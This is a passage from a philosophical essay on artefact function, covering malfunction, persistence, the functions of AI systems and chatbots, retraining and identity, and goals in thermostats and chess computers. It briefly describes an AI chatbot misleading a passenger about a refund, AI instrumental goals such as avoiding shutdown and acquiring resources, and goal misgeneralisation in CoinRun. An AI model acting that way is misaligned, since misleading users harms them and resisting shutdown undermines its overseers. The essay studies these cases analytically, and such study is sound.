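In all four accounts, the screwdriver's function depends on something outside it, whether a designer, a plan, a history of copying or a larger system. This raises the question of what happens to the function when circumstances change. Asking whether functions persist may mean asking whether an idle or broken object still has its function, whether an object can outlast its function, or whether a function keeps a whole kind of object in existence.

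### Idle, misused and broken things

Nearly everyone agrees that a screwdriver lying in a drawer is still for turning screws. Storing it does not change its designer's intention, the plan for using it or the history of screwdrivers. Only the causal-role account makes its function doubtful, and even on that account one could say that the screwdriver contributes to the household's ability to make repairs.

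Misuse and breakage need a more careful treatment, which Baker offers in her definition of malfunction. An event is a malfunction of an artefact if and only if it meets two conditions:

1. It is a failure to perform the artefact's intended function, and performing that function is physically possible.
2. It occurs when a competent operator tries to use the artefact for that function, under the conditions for which its designers made it.

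A car that won't start because it has run out of petrol fails the second condition, since nobody designs a car to run without fuel. So does a computer that does nothing useful when a two-year-old uses it. A screwdriver that slips off a paint tin also fails the condition, because its user isn't trying to turn a screw.

The first condition deals with amulets and perpetual motion machines. Baker takes "perpetual motion machine" to mean a machine that someone intended to produce perpetual motion. People built such machines for centuries, so perpetual motion machines exist and have a function, although the laws of physics prevent them from performing it. She reserves "malfunction" for functions that a thing could physically perform, so a perpetual motion machine that stops has not malfunctioned, and neither has an amulet that fails to harm its owner's enemies.

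This is a sensible way to use the word, but it conflicts with Baker's claim that nothing has a function unless it can malfunction. By her own definition, an amulet has a function and can never malfunction. She could drop the general claim and keep the definition, since few of her other arguments seem to depend on amulets.

According to Baker, malfunctions can result from damage and wear, but also from a bad choice of material, such as soft metal for a key, or a bad design, such as that of the Ford Pinto's petrol tanks, which exploded on impact. An artefact can therefore malfunction the first time anyone uses it.

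Her definition covers events, but a thing can be faulty while nothing is happening to it. Toyoshima and Jansen use the example of a car with a fuel-soaked ignition plug. Under a distinction from Jansen's earlier work, the car *has* a malfunction all night in the garage, because it wouldn't start if someone tried, but it *is malfunctioning* only when someone turns the key and the engine fails to start. A car in working order that is chained to a concrete block has no malfunction, because no car has the function of driving while chained to concrete.

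The ignition plug shows why we shouldn't equate a function with an ability. Basic Formal Ontology, a standard scheme for classifying what exists, treats a function as a kind of disposition, which a thing has because of its physical make-up. If the car's function were simply its disposition to drive, the wet plug would remove both, and the car would have no function to fail to perform. Toyoshima and Jansen think that functions can still be grounded in dispositions of some kind, but a broken thing must somehow keep its function without being able to perform it.

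In *Being and Time* (1927), the German philosopher Martin Heidegger argued that, strictly speaking, there is no such thing as a single piece of equipment. A hammer is a tool only within a context that includes nails, boards, a workbench and the house that someone is building. He thought we rarely notice this context while the work goes well, but that when the hammer breaks, the carpenter suddenly sees what he needed it for.

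Suppose a storm washes a hammer up on an island where nobody has ever seen a nail. On Baker's account, it is still a hammer and still has the function its designer gave it. On Heidegger's account, it is hard to see how it could be a hammer there, because the islanders have none of the equipment or work that would give it that use. A hammer lying idle on a carpenter's bench does not raise this difficulty, because the related equipment is still around it.

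Heidegger's view is partly right. Toyoshima and Jansen note that a key loses its ability to open a particular lock when someone destroys the lock, although the key itself has not changed. Baker can accept this, because the key could keep its function without the ability, as the car with the wet plug did. Her definition also mentions the conditions for which designers make a thing, and for a hammer those presumably include nails. The remaining dispute is whether the context must still exist or need only have existed when someone designed the tool. The purely plan-based view that Houkes and Vermaas discuss lies between these positions, because on that view an artefact lasts until its community discards or forgets the plan for using it.

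### Whether the object survives losing its function

On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up as it re-entered the atmosphere, scattering pieces over several American states. Most people would say that the shuttle stopped existing. Baker uses the case to criticise two views according to which, strictly speaking, nothing stopped existing.

Eliminativists such as Peter van Inwagen hold that the only concrete objects are living organisms and "simples", the smallest bits of matter. On this view, there was never a shuttle, only simples arranged in the shape of one. Van Inwagen can still translate ordinary talk about artefacts, taking "the house that Jack built" to be about simples that Jack arranged housewise. Reductionists accept that there are shuttles but say that each is only a sum of bits of matter. Baker associates this view with David Lewis, though she adds that, as far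 as she knows, he never explicitly discussed artefacts. On both views, all that changed in 2003 was how the bits of matter were arranged.

Baker's own "constitution view" is that particles made up *Columbia* without being identical to it. The particles survived the accident and the shuttle didn't. She explains the relation with the example of a wooden-handled hammer that weighs half a kilogram and costs 20 euros. The hammer gets its weight from the wood and steel, which would weigh half a kilogram whether or not they formed a hammer, but the wood and steel get their price from the hammer, since they are worth 20 euros only because they form one.

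On this view an artefact belongs essentially to its kind, and its intended function makes it a member of that kind. A hammer therefore couldn't survive losing its function, but it can survive losing the ability to perform it. Baker imagines someone using a hammer with a rubber head on stone until the head falls to pieces. She says it is still a hammer and still has its intended function, though it may never perform it again. She accepts that there is no sharp line between a broken hammer and something that isn't a hammer, and concludes that reality itself is vague.

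Houkes and Vermaas suggest that one might use a stricter test, by which a thing stops being a car once it becomes impossible, or generally irrational, to carry out the plan for using it as one. A car wrecked beyond repair is then only twisted steel and plastic, and toothpaste used to fill a crack in a wall has become filler. By this test, Baker's ruined hammer would no longer be a hammer.

Baker complains that her opponents can't take statements such as "the space shuttle broke up" at face value. This is unlikely to worry van Inwagen, who openly offers translations of such statements. Her better argument is that a thing can depend on minds and still be real. Debts couldn't exist in a world without beliefs and intentions, but they are not like dreams or after-images. This removes one reason for denying that hammers and their functions exist, though it doesn't show that a hammer is something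 over and above its wood and steel.

Metaphysicians in this debate often claim that common sense is on their side. Rose (2014), in *Persistence through function preservation*, tested what people actually think, using participants recruited online. One story concerned John, who built a rowboat called *Drifter*, replaced every plank over the years and then built a second boat from the old planks. Two of his friends disagree about which boat is *Drifter*. Other participants read a similar story about an organism or a rock that relieved John's eczema. Depending on the version, the object with new parts kept the original's function, or the one rebuilt from the old parts did, or the story mentioned no function. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (the object with new parts is the original) to 7 (the rebuilt one is). The 320 usable answers had these averages:

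| Object | The one with new parts keeps the function | No function mentioned | The one rebuilt from old parts keeps the function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rowboat | 2.79 | 3.75 | 5.03 |
| Organism | 2.94 | 3.72 | 4.81 |
| Rock | 3.27 | 4.16 | 5.75 |

Participants' answers depended on the object's function, and the kind of object made no significant difference. Participants may have assumed that John wouldn't lend his friends a broken boat, so in a second study the friends only wanted to paint a picture of *Drifter*, and the rock and the organism had functions that were of no use to people. The answers showed the same pattern.

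Rose then gave participants stories in which someone hits a rock with a hammer, and asked whether the rock survived. In one pair of stories, a rock glowed because of microorganisms living on it, and John broke it into three pieces to help them reach the minerals inside. On a scale from 1 (definitely survived) to 7 (definitely destroyed), the average rating was 3.27 when the glow continued and 4.93 when it stopped. When John only dented a glowing rock and its glow went out, the average was 4.56, compared with 2.06 for an ordinary dented rock. In the last study, a rock supplied nutrients to tiny worms. Participants judged its survival by whether it kept supplying them, and it made no significant difference whether the hammer had dented the rock or turned it to dust.

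These effects are large, but some of the averages are modest. A smashed rock that kept glowing scored 3.73, only slightly on the "survived" side of the midpoint, and the answers varied widely. People might also have been responding to whether the object had got better or worse. Rose, Schaffer and Tobia (2020), in *Folk teleology drives persistence judgments*, tested this explanation against purpose in four studies, and their causal models pointed to purpose as the direct influence.

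It isn't clear that this helps Baker. She thinks a hammer outlasts its usefulness, whereas many of Rose's participants leaned towards saying that a rock that was only dented was gone once it stopped glowing. They might judge a hammer differently, since all the stories about damage concerned rocks. Rose thinks metaphysicians should ignore these judgements because rocks aren't for anything, so the judgements must come from a superstitious view of nature. One could object that boats are for something, so it is reasonable to think about their purpose. But people treated the boat much as they treated the rock, which makes it harder to argue that their judgements about boats reflect special insight into artefacts.

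### Whether a function is whatever keeps a kind of thing in production

In 2023 the philosopher Clint Hurshman proposed that an artefact's function consists of the effects it has that help its kind persist. A kind, such as screwdrivers, can persist even when one of its members breaks.

This resembles the selected-effects account, but function depends on what sustains the kind now rather than on what led people to copy it in the past. If builders stopped using slotted screws, and shops kept selling flat-bladed screwdrivers only because people wanted them for opening paint tins, then opening tins would be the screwdriver's function, even if every designer still had screws in mind.

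Hurshman's example is the mobile phone. Phones stay in production today partly because they make money for companies, and on his theory this effect is part of their function. He accepts that if phones persisted without depending on profit, they might have a different function and so be a different kind of artefact. His view opposes what Houkes and Vermaas say about "market-share-enlargers". It also conflicts with the view of Vaesen (2011), who agrees in *The functional bias of the dual nature of technical artefacts program* that makers intend their products to be marketable and easy to manufacture, but denies that these features are functions.

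Hurshman counts a company's profit as part of what a phone is for because talk of functions guides people in using technology and dealing with its unwanted effects. If a phone interrupts its owner all day because of a faulty setting, she should get it repaired. If the interruptions help to keep phones profitable, there is nothing to repair, and making the phone better at its current function could make things worse. She would do better to change how she uses it, or to support changes in the conditions that make such phones profitable. Hurshman sees a similar danger in psychiatry, where calling a condition a dysfunction suggests that treatment should restore an earlier working order, although some of these conditions may themselves have functions for which they were selected.

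The advice is good, but one can follow it without accepting the theory. Vaesen describes the Tricho System, a machine from the 1920s that removed unwanted hair by aiming X-rays at the customer's face, but also caused skin cancer. He says that the machine performed its function but did too much harm in the process, because we expect artefacts to avoid certain effects as well as to produce others. On his account, too, making the machine better at removing hair would have been the wrong response, and he can say this without claiming that the machine's function was to make money for its inventor, Dr Geyser.

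Hurshman's theory also has odd implications for some good products. A phone that lasted twenty years would delight its owner, but if it ruined the company that sold it, it would do badly at one of the things that keep phones in production. Hurshman can reply that he is a pluralist, and that guiding people's responses to unwanted effects is only one use of the word "function". For that use, someone still has to find out which effects keep a technology in production, and he leaves this to social scientists.

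## What functions AI systems have, and how functions differ from goals

Suppose a railway company puts a chatbot on its website to answer passengers' questions about refunds. The company rents the underlying language model from an AI developer, which trained it first to predict text and then, by reinforcement learning, to produce replies that people rate highly. A passenger whose train arrived ninety minutes late asks whether she can get a refund. The railway's rules entitle her to one, but the chatbot very politely tells her that she can't have it. She believes the answer and gives the conversation a thumbs-up.

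Whether the chatbot has performed its function depends on the account of function. The philosophers who developed these accounts mostly weren't thinking of chatbots, so the answers in this table are extrapolations from their views.

| What fixes the function | What the chatbot is for | Did it succeed with this passenger? |
|---|---|---|
| The designer's intention | Giving correct answers about refunds | No |
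| The plans that people have for using it | Finding out whether a refund is due | No |
| The effects that training selected | Producing likely text, and replies that raters like | Probably |
| Its contribution to a larger system | Reducing the number of calls to the railway's staff | Yes |
| The effects that keep its kind in production | Saving money for railways and earning it for developers | Yes, unless she finds out |

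Even the first row is a simplification, because the chatbot has several designers. The developer intended a general assistant, and the railway wanted a refund adviser. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, argues more generally that AI systems have several levels, from hardware to the finished service, and that people may impose conflicting ends at different levels. Users can add functions too. If passengers discover that the chatbot writes good letters of complaint, and share a plan for using it that way, then writing those letters is a function relative to that plan, even if the railway objects.

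It is hardest to say what training selected for. In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) takes the proper function of language models to be solving cloze tasks, which are fill-in-the-gap exercises. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) call next-token prediction only the "proximate" function. They think a model also acquires "ultimate" functions, such as stating facts correctly, when people rate its replies for truthfulness. But raters who reward polite, confident replies without checking the facts are selecting for politeness and confidence, even if they were told to reward truthfulness. On the selected-effect account, a developer can therefore be wrong about its own product's function.

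On the causal-role account, an AI system's function depends on which larger system one wants to explain. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Ferrario, 2025) gives the example of a spam filter's role within an email system. If a railway's customer service is explained as a way of limiting refunds, a chatbot so tiresome that passengers gave up on their claims would perform its function very well.

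Someone who says a chatbot has only the purpose we gave it therefore needs to say who "we" are. The developer, the railway, the raters and the passengers all have some claim to be included, and in this case they disagree about whether anything went wrong.

### Misfunction and dysfunction

Most people would call an AI system's wrong answer a malfunction. In *On Malfunctioning Software* (2015), the philosophers Luciano Floridi, Nir Fresco and Giuseppe Primiero divide malfunctions into two kinds. An artefact dysfunctions when it can't do what it is supposed to do, or sometimes fails to do it. It misfunctions when it may do its job but also has unintended and undesirable effects. A toaster with a dead heating element dysfunctions, while one that browns the bread but gives off a smell of hot plastic misfunctions. They argue that a software type, meaning the program itself rather than a particular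 copy, can misfunction in a limited sense but can't dysfunction.

The argument relies on the fact that programs don't break the way toasters do. When a toaster breaks, usually because a part has worn out, it no longer matches its design, though other toasters of the same model still do. A program has no parts that wear out. If a spreadsheet program adds up a column wrongly, every copy will do the same in the same circumstances, so this copy isn't failing to match a sound design. The programmers designed it badly, but it isn't broken. If one copy fails because of a damaged disk, the fault lies in the hardware.

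Whether the spreadsheet program malfunctions is partly a matter of definition. Baker counts bad design as a cause of malfunction, as with the Ford Pinto's petrol tanks, so on her definition the program does malfunction. Still, software does not wear out, and neither do trained networks, because their weights are numbers that can be copied repeatedly without degrading.

The rest of the argument fits trained networks less well. It assumes that a failure at the task is a gap between what the programmers should have written and what they wrote, but nobody wrote the network's weights. The developer wrote a training program, which may have run as specified and still produced a model that gets refunds wrong. The chatbot's mistake would count as a design error if "design" also covered the choice of training text and the instructions to the raters. Even then, there may be no faulty line that a programmer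 could find and correct, as there is in a spreadsheet program, and nobody could have said in advance which weights would be right. Saying that the model has a design error may therefore add very little to saying that it does its job badly.

The distinction between misfunction and dysfunction also depends on which function is meant. If the function of the railway's chatbot is to answer passengers' questions, a false answer is a failure at the task itself, but if its function is to produce likely text, a fluent falsehood may not be a failure at all. Floridi, Fresco and Primiero can take the function from a program's specification, but the chatbot has no single specification that settles which function it has.

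### Whether training gives a model's internal states functions

Philosophers also disagree about whether the patterns of activity inside a network have functions. They care mainly because functions might explain how such a pattern can be *about* something. The published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) sets two conditions for this. An internal state must stand in the right causal and informational relation to something in the world, and a history of selection must have given the state the function of carrying that information.

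The second condition makes error possible. Certain neurons in the visual system have the function of detecting edges, because natural selection kept them for doing so. When one fires without an edge in view, that is an error. Smoke carries information about fire but doesn't have the function of doing so, which is why smoke without fire isn't an error.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that language models can meet both conditions. The models' training text carries information about the world because people who live in the world wrote it. Similarly, most people know of enriched uranium only from what others have said, but their thoughts are still about uranium. As for selection, when reinforcement learning rewards truthful replies, the internal states that help produce those replies persist because they carry information about the facts.

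Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest, more tentatively, that learning to predict text may be enough in some narrow domains. Networks trained only on the moves of a board game can develop internal states that track the position on the board, and those states affect the moves the networks produce.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, think that training is a kind of artificial selection, since weights that reduce prediction errors are more likely to survive. They admit that mutations in nature are random, whereas a training algorithm moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error. Training also usually revises a single set of weights rather than selecting from a population of rivals. In both respects it looks more like learning than evolution. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept this, because they draw on the philosopher Nicholas Shea's theory, on which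 learning can also supply the history that a function needs.

#### Identical models with different histories

Søgaard raises a more awkward problem for this view. If a developer fine-tunes a model that is already so good that no weight changes, the original and fine-tuned models are identical. Yet on this view, the words of one refer to the world while the words of the other may not. Engineers constantly copy and back up models, so whether a copy understood anything would depend on its copying history, which Søgaard finds absurd.

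In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined "Swampman", a being physically identical to an ordinary person but with none of that person's past. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) treats the case as a challenge to any theory that bases content only on evolutionary history, and recommends Shea's theory because it loosens that requirement.

This isn't a very strong objection to history-based functions. Two indistinguishable pieces of metal can be a screwdriver in one community and a tin opener in another, and nobody finds that absurd. It is a stronger objection to history-based understanding, because we expect understanding to affect what a thing can do.

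#### What the raters selected

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, challenges the claim about history more directly. It argues that when a model has only learned to predict text, its internal states represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning then redirects those states towards what people believe, as expressed in texts and in raters' annotations.

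A rater who wrongly believes that the railway's refunds start at two hours will reward its chatbot for the wrong answer. Selection therefore favours a state that tracks the raters' opinions over one that tracks the facts when the raters are wrong, and favours neither when they are right. Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that people's beliefs generally depend on the facts, but that supports their first condition and not their second.

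The challenge seems right about ratings from people. It is weaker where the reward comes from an automatic check, since whether a program crashes doesn't depend on what anyone believes about it. It is also weaker for robots. Coelho Mollo and Millière point to recent models that learn from images, language and bodily movements together, in which some internal states persist because they help the system choose actions that change the world in a particular way.

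#### Functions without a history

A third position defines functions without reference to history. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a contribution to the 2026 meeting of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, proposes "deployment functions". An AI system has the deployment function of doing something if people design, deploy or use it to do that thing. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if its training rewarded something else. A part of the network has the function of doing something if doing it contributes to the system's function.

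Hurshman argued in 2024 that the parts of an opaque network can't get functions from anyone's intentions, because the engineers have no beliefs about how the parts work. The proposal's answer uses the example of Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plates that resist cracking. The Romans didn't know about these plates, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea. The minerals contribute to that survival by forming the plates, so on this proposal forming them is the minerals' function.

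This account works well for an engineer who wants to repair a model, since she cares about what its parts contribute to its present job, not what they did during training. But the definition is too broad as it stands. If a fraudster uses the railway's chatbot to write fake refund notices, writing them becomes one of its deployment functions, and when it refuses, it fails to do something it is supposed to do. A supporter could give priority to the intentions of recognised deployers, much as Houkes and Vermaas give priority to some use plans. Someone would then have to decide whether the developer's or the railway's intentions take priority.

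Whichever side is right, even simple systems can have internal functions. Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on a blog post by Coelho Mollo and Millière, points out that the internal states of any PID controller, a common device that can keep an oven at a set temperature, are also there because they guide successful behaviour. He meant this as an objection, but one could equally accept that the controller's states have functions and conclude that having them is not much of an achievement. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a system can have internal states with content without having a mind, understanding language or being conscious.

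### When a retrained system is still the same system

Developers retrain AI systems regularly, which raises the question of how much of a system can change before it becomes a different one. Ferrario, a philosopher in Zürich, thinks that the need for retraining belongs to the nature of these artefacts. His answer adapts a theory by Massimiliano Carrara and Pieter Vermaas, on which an artefact's identity depends on its function together with the setting in which people design and use it. In the version that Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, gives, an AI system persists from one time to another if the following stay the same:

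1. its techno-function, which is the technical task that its makers designed it for, such as predicting credit risk;
2. its trustworthiness profile, the list of requirements it must meet to count as working properly, such as accuracy and fairness;
3. its trustworthiness level, a single measure of how well it meets them.

The weights don't appear on this list, so a developer can change all of them without necessarily producing a new system.

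His example is a program that sorts patients in a hospital's emergency department into high and low priority. A respiratory disease breaks out and affects mostly older people, so the patients no longer resemble those in the training data. The provider retrains the model overnight for about a month, adds constraints to make it fairer to different age groups, and adds explanations of how a patient could have received a different priority. The hospital's own engineers make further changes. The program's accuracy is stable, and the provider insists it is still the same system, but many clinicians disagree.

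The clinicians are probably right by Ferrario's criterion. The new fairness constraints and explanations changed the trustworthiness profile, so the old system no longer exists unless the provider's documentation allowed for such changes in advance. The answer has legal consequences, because the European Union's AI Act calls for a new assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification", and the provider in the example has sold licences to twelve institutions.

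The third requirement is a problem because Ferrario asked in 2025 only for "compatible" levels of trustworthiness. If that means levels that are close enough, each night's system could be the same as the previous night's even though the last is much less trustworthy than the first. But if Monday's system is the same as Tuesday's, and Tuesday's is the same as Wednesday's, then Monday's must be the same as Wednesday's. Requiring exactly the same level avoids the contradiction, but then a slight overall decline is enough to end a system's existence. This may not matter much to a regulator, who has to draw a line somewhere, but it is an odd result in metaphysics.

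Ferrario's criterion depends on what people require of a system, not on how it works. If the hospital used the same weights to pick patients for a drug trial, the techno-function would change, so by this criterion the system would change too, even though the network stayed the same.

### Having a function and pursuing a goal

A system's goals depend on how its behaviour adjusts when conditions change. A new owner can give the system a new function just by having new plans for it, but can't give it a goal without changing something in the system or its inputs.

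A heart has a function, pumping blood, but no goal. It beats faster when a person runs, but largely because nerves and hormones drive it. If a clot blocks an artery, the heart doesn't try to find another route for the blood. The body as a whole regulates its blood pressure, and perhaps that counts as a goal, but it would be the body's goal, which the heart helps to achieve.

A guide dog has a function that people gave it, which is to lead a blind person safely. It also has goals, which sometimes coincide with that function. For example, trainers teach guide dogs to ignore the command to walk forward when a car is coming, and a good dog will wait, or find a way round an obstacle it has never met before. But a dog that drags its owner across the park after a squirrel fails at its function because it is pursuing a conflicting goal.

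A retired teacher who sets out to walk down every street in her town has a goal with no obvious function. Nobody gave her this task, and natural selection can hardly have favoured it. A follower of Millikan might answer that the project has a function derived from the history of people's ability to form intentions. But then the project has a function because the teacher has the goal, so the function can't be the source of her goal.

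Having a function therefore neither gives a system a goal nor prevents it from having one. People make both mistakes about AI. They infer that a system wants to help us because it was built to help us, or that it doesn't want anything because it is only for answering questions.

A variant of the Swampman thought experiment illustrates the difference between functions and goals. If lightning assembled a dog in a swamp, with no ancestors, trainer or owner, then on most accounts neither the dog nor its organs would have a function, yet it would presumably look for food. Some philosophers would deny that it wants food, because its inner states lack the history that would make them about food. But the dog would still go round a fallen tree to reach a rabbit, and that kind of adjustment is what matters for having a goal. Similarly, two copies of one language model will behave alike in the same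 circumstances, whatever their owners had in mind, so if one is pursuing something, the other is too.

A system's function can still be evidence about its goals. If training repeatedly rewarded an outcome, one way for a network to do well is to become a system that pursues that outcome, just as natural selection produced animals that look for food. This is a good reason to check whether a trained system has goals, but it isn't proof, because natural selection also produced hearts, which have the function of pumping blood but have no goals.

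### Ends that come from outside

One could reply that dogs and teachers are living things, whereas an artefact's ends always come from somebody else. Fourie bases a careful version of this view on Aristotle's contrast between natural things and artefacts. A wooden bed burns because it is wood, not because it is a bed. AI systems may have feedback loops and may even modify themselves, but their ends, such as serving users or maximising reward, come from design, training and deployment. According to Fourie, these ends do not arise from the nature of silicon, just as being a place to sleep does not arise from the nature of wood.

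Fourie calls the imposed end the artefact's function, but also writes of "the goal of a bed, to be slept on". If the two words mean the same thing, every artefact with a function has a goal, and Fourie's view doesn't support the claim that tools have no goals. In the sense in which a guide dog has goals and a heart doesn't, a bed has no goal, because it does nothing to get anyone to sleep on it.

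A system can pursue an end that someone else chose, as working dogs do. Fourie could answer that training a dog works only because the dog already has an animal's nature, with appetites for trainers to build on, while an AI system is made only of silicon. But the carbon and water in a dog have no appetite for food either. The dog's appetites must come from how its materials are organised, and Fourie himself stresses that organisation comes in levels, with chips serving as material for trained models and models as material for services. The nature of silicon therefore doesn't settle whether a trained model pursues anything. An Aristotelian can still insist that only a natural thing has ends of its *own*, but that leaves open whether an AI system has goals that came from others.

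Fourie's main argument even seems to need such goals. It concerns instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown, which are useful for reaching many other ends. Fourie explains them by what Aristotle called hypothetical necessity, the idea that certain things must be in place if an end is to come about. Aristotle's example is a saw, which has to be made of iron if it is to cut. But the smith gets the iron, not the saw. For an AI system to acquire resources because its task requires them, something in the system has to respond to the requirement. Fourie accordingly writes of an imposed end "pursued over extended horizons", a description that doesn't fit an artefact such as a bed.

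People may also not impose every end that a trained system has. Fourie mentions goal misgeneralisation, in which a system stays competent but pursues something other than what its training rewarded. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues published a well-known example from CoinRun, a video game in which a character jumps over obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the trained system often ran past it to the end, still avoiding the obstacles on the way. This might have been a habit of moving right rather than a goal, but if it was a goal, nobody had intended it.

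Fourie allows for such cases by adding that training, users' inputs and infrastructure can combine, almost by chance, to produce behaviour that the imposed end doesn't require. The causes of that behaviour are still outside the system, but so are many of the causes of the retired teacher's ambition to walk down every street, such as someone giving her a map.

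## Whether a thermostat or a chess computer has goals

Suppose someone sets a thermostat to 20 °C in a room that is at 18 °C. Engineers call the chosen temperature the set point, and the difference between it and the reading, here 2 °C, the error. A simple thermostat might follow this rule:

- at 19 °C or below, switch the heater on;
- at 21 °C or above, switch it off;
- anywhere in between, leave the heater as it is.

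The thermostat switches the heater on at 18 °C. The heater keeps running as the room warms through 19 °C and 20 °C, and the thermostat switches it off at 21 °C. The room then cools to 19 °C, when the heater comes on again. This is negative feedback, because the device's action changes its next reading, and its response to that reading keeps the error small. If someone opens a window, the heater runs for longer, although the thermostat has no information about windows.

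If a goal is an outcome that a system adjusts towards when conditions change, then a thermostat set to 20 °C has the goal of keeping the room at about that temperature. People disagree about whether this is obvious or absurd.

### Purpose as feedback

The best-known scientific case for taking the idea of machine goals seriously is an essay that Norbert Wiener, Julian Bigelow and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth wrote during the Second World War. They wanted to make "purpose" a respectable scientific term. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the essay to Wiener and Bigelow's attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device that would forecast where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it.

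In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) call behaviour purposeful if it can be interpreted as directed towards a final condition, in which the thing reaches a definite relation to some other object or event. They deny that all machines are purposeful. A clock was designed for a purpose, but its hands aren't moving towards any final condition. People use guns for purposes, but reaching a goal is no part of how a gun works. A target-seeking torpedo, however, uses signals from the target to correct its course. They reserve the word "teleological" for behaviour controlled in this way, by how far the thing still is from its goal.

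They thought the same analysis applied to living things. A patient with a damaged cerebellum may seem normal at rest, but when he lifts a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings further and further from side to side until the water spills. A machine that overcorrects its errors behaves in much the same way. They therefore suggested that the cerebellum's main job is to control the feedback involved in purposeful movement.

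Rosenblueth and colleagues also separated predictive from non-predictive feedback. An amoeba follows the source it is reacting to, whereas a cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse will be. They don't discuss thermostats, but the simple thermostat above would count as non-predictive, like the amoeba.

The definition rightly separates the thermostat from a toaster with a timer, which doesn't monitor its progress. But it also includes the float valve in a toilet cistern, and it doesn't require a device to select its actions based on their expected effects.

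Suppose an electrician connects the thermostat to an air conditioner by mistake. At 18 °C the thermostat switches it on, the room cools to 17 °C, and the air conditioner keeps running. The thermostat has no way to detect that "on" now makes the error larger. A system that selected its actions by their effects would leave the air conditioner off once it had information about the mistake. Some mathematical definitions of agency make this difference precise. The thermostat therefore has a goal in the cybernetic sense, but it isn't an agent in the sense that distinguishes a cat from a fire.

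### McCarthy's three beliefs

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", went further and said that thermostats have beliefs, though he admits in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that this was partly a provocation. His thermostat follows the rule above. He ascribes to it the goal that the room should be OK and three possible beliefs: the room is too cold, too hot, or OK. He does not ascribe to it any beliefs about whether the heat is on, who won the battle of Waterloo, or its own beliefs.

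McCarthy chose the thermostat because it is simple enough to show what ascribing a belief involves. He doesn't claim that anyone needs beliefs to understand it. He considers the ascription legitimate if it gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps us to understand, predict or repair the machine. Thermostats measure temperature in many different ways, but the same three beliefs fit all of them. He would ascribe no beliefs to a stone, because it has no behaviour for them to explain.

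McCarthy also gives an example from his own house, where it had become too hot upstairs. He considered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was cold. Neither was mistaken. The valve was stuck, so a controller could not shut off the flow of hot water. The example shows how talk of beliefs can help someone find a fault. But the system had no way of registering that its action had failed. McCarthy thought that a better system would know whether its actions had succeeded, and adapt when they hadn't.

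In 1980 the philosopher John Searle used the thermostat as an argument against McCarthy. Searle argued that we know from the start that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so any theory that denies this is thereby refuted. He later recalled asking McCarthy which beliefs his thermostat had. McCarthy gave him the three beliefs, and Searle said he admired McCarthy's courage. Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reproduces the passage.

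In Searle's more famous argument from 1980, a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook for handling the symbols. The person gives good answers without understanding any of them. Searle concluded that running the right program isn't enough for understanding.

Searle's objection to the thermostat won't persuade anyone who doubts his starting point. But McCarthy's case looks weak even by his own standard. If we say that a woman believes the room is too cold, we usually expect her to put on a jumper, close the window, or complain to the landlord. The same sentence about a thermostat lets us predict only that the heater will come on. So the sentence hardly gives the same information in both cases, and McCarthy himself says that the thermostat need not understand the concept "too cold". None of this affects the cybernetic claim, because a device can correct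 an error without having any beliefs about it.

### Dennett's intentional stance

Daniel Dennett agreed with McCarthy that it is worth ascribing beliefs and desires to something when doing so helps us predict its behaviour, but he tried to explain why thermostats seem so much less like believers than people do. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he had already proposed the term "intentional system" for anything whose behaviour we can at least sometimes explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it.

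Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we use its physical make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as designed, so we can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The intentional stance has four steps:

1. Decide to treat the thing as a rational agent.
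2. Work out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out which desires it ought to have, on the same basis.
4. Predict that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs.

A chess computer is a good candidate for the intentional stance. Suppose it would lose a rook a few moves after taking your knight. We assume that it has worked this out and wants to keep the rook, so we predict that it will leave the knight alone. A typical position allows many legal moves, but Dennett estimates that only about half a dozen have any merit. We often can't predict which of those the computer will choose, but we can rule out nearly all the other legal moves, and hardly anyone could do as well by tracing the program's instructions.

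An obvious worry is that the method works on everything. Dennett supposes that the lectern in his lecture hall believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. We could then correctly predict that it will stay put. He rejects this case because we already knew what the lectern would do, and invented its beliefs and desires to fit.

The thermostat is a harder case. A householder who doesn't understand how it works can predict it quite well by supposing that it wants the room at 20 °C, but an engineer doesn't need that assumption. Dennett didn't want to conclude that the thermostat has beliefs for the householder and none for the engineer. By the same reasoning, we would have no beliefs for Martians who could predict every movement of our bodies from physics.

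Dennett answers that the Martians would miss something real. They could predict exactly how a stockbroker's finger will move as he phones in an order for 500 shares in General Motors. But from the finger movements alone, they wouldn't see what this call has in common with the countless other ways he could have placed the same order, with the same effect on the market. Dennett says we are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but whether it succeeds is an objective fact.

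#### Why the thermostat is at the lower edge

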